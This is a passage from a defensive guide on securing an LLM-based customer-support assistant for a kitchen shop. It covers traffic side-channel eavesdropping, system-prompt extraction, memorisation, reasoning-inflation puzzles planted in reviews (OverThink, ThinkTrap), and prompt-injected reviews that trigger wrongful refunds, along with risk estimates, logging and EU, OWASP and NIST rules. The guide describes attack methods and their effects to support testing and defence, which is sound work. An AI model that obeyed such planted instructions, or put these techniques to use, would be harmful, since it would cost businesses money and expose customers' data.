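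*Whisper Leak*, by the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025), tested whether an eavesdropper, such as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, could pick out one sensitive topic from ordinary traffic. The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted responses and trained classifiers on the packet sizes and times. They kept a fifth of the money-laundering questions out of training so that the classifiers had to recognise new wordings.

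A classifier scores 100% if it finds every target conversation without a false alarm. Classifiers scored above 98% for most of the models, often using packet sizes alone. Target conversations with Google's and Amazon's models were harder to identify, with scores of 71% to 84%.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected their results to a network with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one about money laundering. The projection suggested that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper could catch a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. This is their most alarming result but also their least certain, because their other figures imply that each test contained only about 2,340 ordinary conversations. A single false alarm in a test of that size would equal more than four per 10,000, and would have cut the projected share of correct alerts from 100% to about 4.5%. The researchers themselves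 advise a conservative reading.

They tried three countermeasures on GPT-4o mini, one of the harder models to protect. Random padding, which adds text of varying length to each packet, lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%. Adding fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% but doubled or tripled the traffic. For most of the other models they tested, sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or never replied.

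In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models. From the responses alone, a classifier was right 67.4% of the time about which of six kinds of task a user had set, compared with 16.7% for guessing. It could identify the model more than 95% of the time. The researchers ran open models on their own server without padding, so the study does not show whether the commercial fixes work.

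An integrator can check its own product by recording the network traffic of a few answers. If packet sizes rise and fall with the lengths of the tokens, the packets have no padding. Only the provider can pad the stream it sends, but the integrator can turn off streaming, both from the provider to the integrator's server and from that server to the customer. An eavesdropper would then see little more than the answer's total length and delay. Customers would wait longer for the first word, which may well be justified for a medical or legal assistant but not for a shop answering questions about broken kettles.

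### Assume the system prompt is public

Attackers also try to make a model reveal its system prompt, and it is safest to assume they will succeed. Kaya and colleagues used a forged message to extract prompts from more than half the live sites they tested. *Just Ask* (2026) studies attackers who have only ordinary chat access. These attackers cannot compare the extracted text with the real prompt, so they check whether repeated attempts and different methods produce the same text. Agreement is good evidence that the text is real, but a model could also make up the same text each time.

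A stolen prompt helps a competitor copy the product. It can also help with further attacks, because it may describe the product's defences. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) therefore also measures how useful an extracted prompt is for attacks such as prompt injection.

*PSM* (2025) offers a defence that integrators can use with a rented model, because it only needs to query the model. It automatically searches for protective wording to add to the prompt. Like any instruction, this wording makes a leak less likely but cannot rule it out. Providers can also train models to resist extraction, which reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

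The shop should treat its prompt as public and remove any passwords, discount codes and supplier prices. The prompt can still mention the $200 refund limit if the server does the actual refund checks. To test for leaks, the shop can put a random code in a copy of the prompt, run known extraction attempts and search the replies for the code. Someone also has to read the replies, since a translation or paraphrase could reveal the prompt without including the code.

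### What queries reveal about the model itself

Models memorise some of their training text, and an attacker can try to extract it with queries. Only the provider can fix this for text the provider chose. The shop is responsible if it fine-tunes a model on old support conversations, because one customer's address could then appear in another customer's chat. The shop should remove personal details first. It can also add a few dozen invented customers to the training data and check whether the tuned model will complete their addresses. If it does, the model is memorising records, but a more skilled attacker might still succeed even if this test finds nothing.

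Queries can also reveal parts of the model. Gu and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that used the token probabilities some APIs return to work out the size of a model's internal layers and the weights of the last one. Their own cache audit revealed a smaller detail, that OpenAI's embedding model processes text from left to right, which OpenAI had not published. The model reused a cached prefix even when the rest of the text differed, which is possible only with that design. These leaks expose the provider's intellectual property but do the shop little direct harm.

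### Inputs that make a model think too long

Reasoning models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for it as output. *OverThink* (2025) describes an attack that exploits this by putting a difficult but irrelevant puzzle in a page or document that the model will read. The model works through the puzzle and then gives the expected answer to the user's question, so the user sees nothing wrong. In tests, the attack increased reasoning tokens by up to 46 times on one set of questions and 12.7 times in coding agents. Filters, paraphrasing and guardrails against prompt injection did little to stop it.

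In the shop, an attacker could put the puzzle in a kettle review and raise the cost of every conversation that retrieves it. *ThinkTrap* (2025) covers the simpler case in which the attacker is the user. It searches for prompts that cause very long outputs, using only queries to the service. The attack lengthened answers, used up processor capacity and delayed other users' requests. The researchers sent only a limited number of queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek and ran no stress tests on them, so the evidence that such prompts can slow a whole service comes from models the researchers hosted themselves.

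To test for this attack, the shop can plant a puzzle in a review on a test copy and compare the reported output tokens with those for a neutral review. Reading the replies would not reveal it. Only a provider can train a model to ignore such puzzles, but the shop can choose a lower reasoning setting and cap the output.

### A bill for the web shop

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with at most 128,000 output tokens per request. Suppose a complaint takes three requests, as in the kettle example. Each has 4,000 input tokens, 400 tokens of reasoning and 100 tokens for the tool call or reply. Without caching discounts, the complaint costs

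3 × (4,000 × $10 + 500 × $50) / 1,000,000 = $0.195

| Case | Output tokens per request | Cost of one complaint | Cost of 1,000 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 500 | $0.195 | $195 |
| 46 times the reasoning, no cap | 18,500 | $2.90 | $2,895 |
| Longest possible output, no cap | 128,000 | $19.32 | $19,320 |
| Any attack, output capped at 2,000 | 2,000 at most | $0.42 at most | $420 at most |

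With the cap, the worst case is about twice the ordinary bill instead of about 100 times. A cheaper model also lowers the bill. At list prices, the same numbers of tokens would cost a fifth as much with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 as with Astra.

The drawback of the cap is that the model stops before writing a reply if it uses all 2,000 tokens on a puzzle. The attack then prevents an answer instead of making it expensive. The shop should set the cap somewhat above the longest outputs in its ordinary logs and pass a complaint to staff whenever the model's output reaches the cap.

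An output cap also fails to limit other costs. A user who could paste in a million tokens would cost the shop about $20 for the input alone at Astra's long-context price, so the shop needs a limit on message length. It also needs limits on complaints per customer and on requests per complaint, since a model that keeps calling tools starts a new request each time. The shop can test these limits itself by exceeding each one on purpose. Some relays overstate usage, which could raise the shop's bill if it buys through one.

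### Stolen keys and exhausted budgets

Someone who steals the shop's API key bypasses all of these limits by sending requests straight to the provider. At Astra's prices, 1,000 requests with the longest possible output would cost $6,400. The key therefore belongs on the server, not in code that runs in a customer's browser. The shop can search its public web pages and code repositories for the key, as attackers do.

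A spending limit at the provider still works after a key is stolen. Anthropic (2024) introduced monthly limits for each workspace, so a shop can give its assistant its own workspace with a budget slightly above its normal bill. In an emergency, the shop can archive the workspace, which immediately revokes every key in it but cannot be undone, according to Anthropic's *Workspaces*. If the shop knows which key was stolen, revoking only that key is better.

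A spending limit also lets an attacker shut the assistant down by using up the month's budget. Limits on tokens per minute let an attacker do the same for shorter periods, and OpenAI counts even cheap cached tokens towards these limits. The shop should set an alert well below the monthly limit and have a plain contact form ready for when the assistant stops. It can rehearse a shutdown in a test workspace with a budget of a few dollars.

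## Deciding whether to launch and when to test again

The kitchen shop now has attack success rates, a list of what its assistant may do and some gaps it cannot close. It still has to decide whether to let customers use the assistant.

### An estimate for the kitchen shop

Suppose the assistant reads 20,000 outside texts a month, such as reviews, invoices and courier notes. One in 10,000 is hostile, and 5% of hostile texts succeed. The expected number of hijacks is

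20,000 × 1/10,000 × 5% = 0.1 a month

or 1.2 a year. If hijacks happen independently of each other, the chance of at least one in a year is about 70%. The calculation counts readings, so one hostile review that reaches 300 conversations counts 300 times.

The three inputs differ in reliability. The shop can count the texts in its own logs. The 5% comes from tests, and a cautious shop would use the upper limit of its test result, which is about 1% even if 300 attempts all fail. The share of hostile texts is mostly a guess. One in 10,000 is about 12 times the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages, but the rate in a shop's reviews could be different.

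The shop then multiplies the number of hijacks by the worst action that the product permits.

| Worst action the product permits | Loss per hijack | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Refund a $38 kettle at the price paid | $38 | about $46 |
| Refund up to $200 on any order | $200 | $240 |
| Issue ten such refunds in one conversation | $2,000 | $2,400 |
| Export the whole customer list | Every customer's address | No useful average, but about a 70% chance of at least one export |

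The shop can weigh the refund losses against what the assistant saves. Checking 400 refunds a day by hand, at 30 seconds each, would take about 1,200 hours a year and cost roughly $24,000 at $20 an hour. At $200 per hijack, attackers would have to succeed about 120 times a year before the losses exceeded that cost. This comparison doesn't work for the customer list, because losing it even once could do more harm than the shop can tolerate. The shop should remove the permission that exposes the list before launch, whatever the estimated rate.

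### When an attacker targets the shop

The estimate assumes that hostile texts arrive at a steady background rate. An attacker who finds that a review can trigger refunds will raise both the number of hostile readings and the success rate. Suppose the attacker posts a review of a popular kettle, the search step retrieves it in 500 conversations a month, and the attacker improves the wording until it works 20% of the time. The shop then has 100 hijacks a month, a thousand times the estimate. At $200 each, its monthly loss rises from $20 to $20,000, even though the shop has changed nothing.

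A cap on each action still works here. If the server refunds only the price paid, and only to the original card, 100 wrongful kettle refunds cost $3,800. The money also goes to other customers, so the attacker has little reason to continue. A daily limit on refunds helps less because it has to leave room for 400 ordinary refunds, and three or four extra ones would hardly affect the total. An alert for unusual refunds on a single product would have a better chance of catching them.

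Public incident counts do not give a better estimate of the hostile share. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases for its 2026 list of risks, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), these incidents determined a quarter of the ranking and a vote by practitioners determined the rest. Prompt injection ranked first overall but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

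OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, says fewer clean exploits reach a public database because security teams fight injection hard. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried yet. Vulnerability databases mainly record software flaws, so they could easily miss a theft from one shop.

The vote and the incidents matched much more closely on excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than its job needs. This risk rose from sixth place to third. In a September statement from OWASP (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, recommends assuming that AI will sometimes be fooled and putting enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do.

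The shop should therefore start with the possible harm:

1. Write down the worst permitted action and how often an attacker could repeat it before anyone noticed.
2. If the shop could not absorb that loss, remove the permission or give the decision to an employee.
3. If the remaining risk is still intolerable, do not use a language model for the task. David C gives the same advice.
4. Use the estimated rate only to choose between options whose worst outcome the shop can bear.

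For example, a filter that halves attack success would save only $120 a year under the original estimate with the $200 refund tool. Against the targeted attack, it could save $10,000 a month, unless the attacker found wording that got past it. The shop could also launch with employees approving every refund for the first month, which would provide logs of normal use and limit the harm from an early mistake.

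### Evidence to request from a provider or plugin vendor

A vendor's evidence can include measurements and contractual promises. Measurements describe the product under particular conditions. A contract term gives the shop a right it can enforce, but it does not prove that the vendor complies.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attack results, with the tries allowed, model version, settings and safeguards | How often those attacks worked under those conditions | Other attacks, and the shop's own prompt and tools |
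| Sources of training data and of any text a plugin adds to the context | Who had an opportunity to plant something, if the list is complete | Whether anyone did |
| The right to stay on a fixed version (version pinning) | The vendor has promised not to replace that version without notice | Whether filters and hidden prompts can still change |
| Retention terms for prompts, answers and logs | What the vendor has agreed to keep, for how long and for what purpose | Whether it deletes everything on time, and whether a relay keeps copies |
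| A deadline for reporting incidents | The vendor has accepted a duty to warn the shop | Incidents that the vendor does not discover |

Attack results need the most careful reading, because a vendor that advertises a 1% attack success rate might mean 1% of single attempts or 1% of scenarios after 100 attempts. The shop should also ask whether the testers used adaptive attacks. David C warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and prefers vendors that understand how their product reduces the risk. The shop could ask for an example of an attack that still works, which a vendor that has tested its product seriously should have.

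Using the identifiers in the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues can make these questions more precise. Indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015, and backdoor poisoning is NISTAML.023. A vendor asked about NISTAML.015 would find it harder to answer with jailbreak test results.

The incident clause should cover exposed credentials as well as confirmed thefts. A clause limited to thefts would not have required LiteLLM to warn customers about its exposed master key in the five months before an attacker used it. Data-protection law may also set a deadline for the shop to report a leak of its customers' data, so it needs to hear from its vendors quickly.

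If the shop uses a plugin, it needs the plugin company's answers and that company's terms for renting the model. A small shop can rarely negotiate either contract, but it can read the published terms and choose another vendor if they omit something essential.

### Why approval expires

The shop tests one combination of model, prompts, filters, tools and data. The provider can later retrain the model, rewrite hidden instructions or adjust a filter while selling the service under the same name. Microsoft's repairs to Copilot reached customers this way, and an update can also introduce a new weakness without customers noticing. A model that improves on average can still get worse at the shop's task.

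According to AI News, the European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025) treats a major update, such as retraining on new data, as a new version that needs new security tests. It also requires operators to check their logs for gradual changes in the system's behaviour, which could reveal an unannounced update.

The shop can also look for unannounced changes by repeating a fixed set of attacks. The formula for comparing a relay with the official model works here too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 5% to 10%, the shop needs about 430 independent tests before the change and 430 after. At the 19.5 cents per complaint calculated for GPT-6 Astra, each round of 430 costs about $84. A round of 50 would be cheaper but would reliably detect only a rise to about 25% or more.

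Some events should lead to new tests immediately:

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The provider changes or retires the model version | Everything, including ordinary tasks |
| The shop edits the system prompt, search step or filter | Attacks through every source of outside text |
| The assistant gets a new tool or a higher limit | The worst permitted action, and attacks aimed at that tool |
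| The assistant starts reading a new kind of content | Attacks planted in that content |
| A plugin, relay or add-on changes, or its hash no longer matches | The product with the old and the new component |
| Researchers publish an attack on a similar product | That attack, adapted to the shop |
| Failed tool calls rise, or an action has no explanation | The logged conversations, then variations on them |

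New kinds of content are easy to overlook. The shop might let customers upload photos of broken kettles, for instance, without realizing that a photo can contain instructions. Invicti reports that the 2026 OWASP list extends prompt injection to instructions hidden in images, audio and video, and to instructions that persist in an assistant's memory. If the shop adds a memory feature, testers should plant an instruction in one conversation and check whether it affects later ones.

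The approval should expire even if none of these events occurs. Three months would be reasonable for an assistant that pays refunds, while approval for a text-only assistant could last longer. The official sources do not set an interval for such a shop, so the shop has to choose one based on how much harm an undetected change could do.

### Logs for reconstructing an incident

David C advises developers to log enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output, its tool use and its API calls. To reconstruct an incident, the shop should record the following for every request:

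- the time, the conversation and the logged-in customer
- the full context, with the source of each passage and its exact wording at the time
- the model version, the settings and the hashes of the prompt and tool descriptions
- the complete output, including tool calls that failed
- the result of each server check and what the code then did
- every outside address contacted while the product prepared or displayed the reply

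Suppose an employee finds a refund for an order that nobody complained about. The employee checks the log and finds a review posted three days earlier in the model's context, then searches for that review and finds it in 60 conversations, four of which ended in wrongful refunds. The shop can now correct those payments, delete the review and use the 60 contexts to test a repair. It needs the exact wording from the log because the attacker may have edited the review since. Even with the model's input and output logged, the shop may be unable to reproduce the result if the provider has retired that version of the model.

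arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223* lists audit trails for models, datasets and prompts among the qualities the standard calls for. If the shop fine-tunes a model, it should therefore keep a copy of the training data that went into each version. Otherwise it could not check later whether someone had poisoned the data.

Storing the logs is unlikely to be a problem. If each of 12,000 complaints a month takes three requests of 4,500 tokens, the text comes to roughly 650 megabytes a month. Thirty days would be too short a time to keep them, since some of the Copilot flaws remained open for months after researchers reported them. Because the logs contain customers' names and addresses, the shop should limit who can read them, set a deletion date and store them where the assistant has no access.

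A rehearsal can reveal missing records before a real incident does. One employee plants a hostile review in the test copy, and another tries to find it using only the logs.

### Who is responsible under current rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act contains the most direct legal requirements, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their safeguards must address data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks. The article does not name prompt injection, but a hostile review arguably counts as an adversarial example, which the article describes as an input designed to cause the model to make a mistake.

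These requirements do not apply yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on July 27, 2026, amended the Act to postpone them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples from Annex III. The kitchen shop's support assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but a tool the shop used to screen job applicants probably would.

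The Act also uses the word "provider" differently from the AI industry. Under the Act, a provider is generally the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that builds a hiring assistant on a rented model can therefore be the assistant's provider and have the duties in Article 15. The company that supplies the model has separate duties under the rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025 and became enforceable a year later.

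Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate. It requires the instructions for use to state a system's accuracy, but not how often attacks succeed, even though a system with a Trojan can be highly accurate. More detail should come from technical standards, which the EU's standards bodies had not yet published as of July 2026. Companies that follow the standards will be presumed to comply with the law (Data Protection Report, 2026).

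Some companies may be able to rely on work they do for the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, confirms that meeting that law's essential requirements can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as the product's declaration of conformity covers it. Companies would still have duties after approval, because Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, and Steptoe notes that providers of high-risk systems must have a plan for monitoring them after launch.

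The NIST taxonomy has no legal force. It also contains no recommendation about how much risk is acceptable, so the shop cannot use it to decide whether 1.2 hijacks a year are too many. In December 2026, NIST's page for the taxonomy (Vassilev and colleagues) still listed the March 2025 edition. NIST began collecting information on securing AI agents in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

The current OWASP list, dated August 3, 2026, is also voluntary and covers models used as components of an application. In December 2025, OWASP first published a separate list for agents, which are models that act through tools. The kitchen shop's assistant both answers questions and pays refunds, so the shop should use both lists.

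David C's view that prompt injection may never be fully fixed is advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, not a legal standard. ICAEW reports that the centre published it in December 2025 and added a post on the risks of AI agents in 2026. NCSC New Zealand's joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (May 2026), also covers how organisations should assess the risks of agents before and during use.

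The ETSI standard divides responsibility between developers, system operators and data custodians. The kitchen shop could be all three, because it wrote the refund code, runs the assistant and stores the reviews. It should name one person who can approve the launch and switch off the refund tool at any time. That person should sign a short record of the tested versions, the worst permitted action, the known gaps and the date the approval ends.
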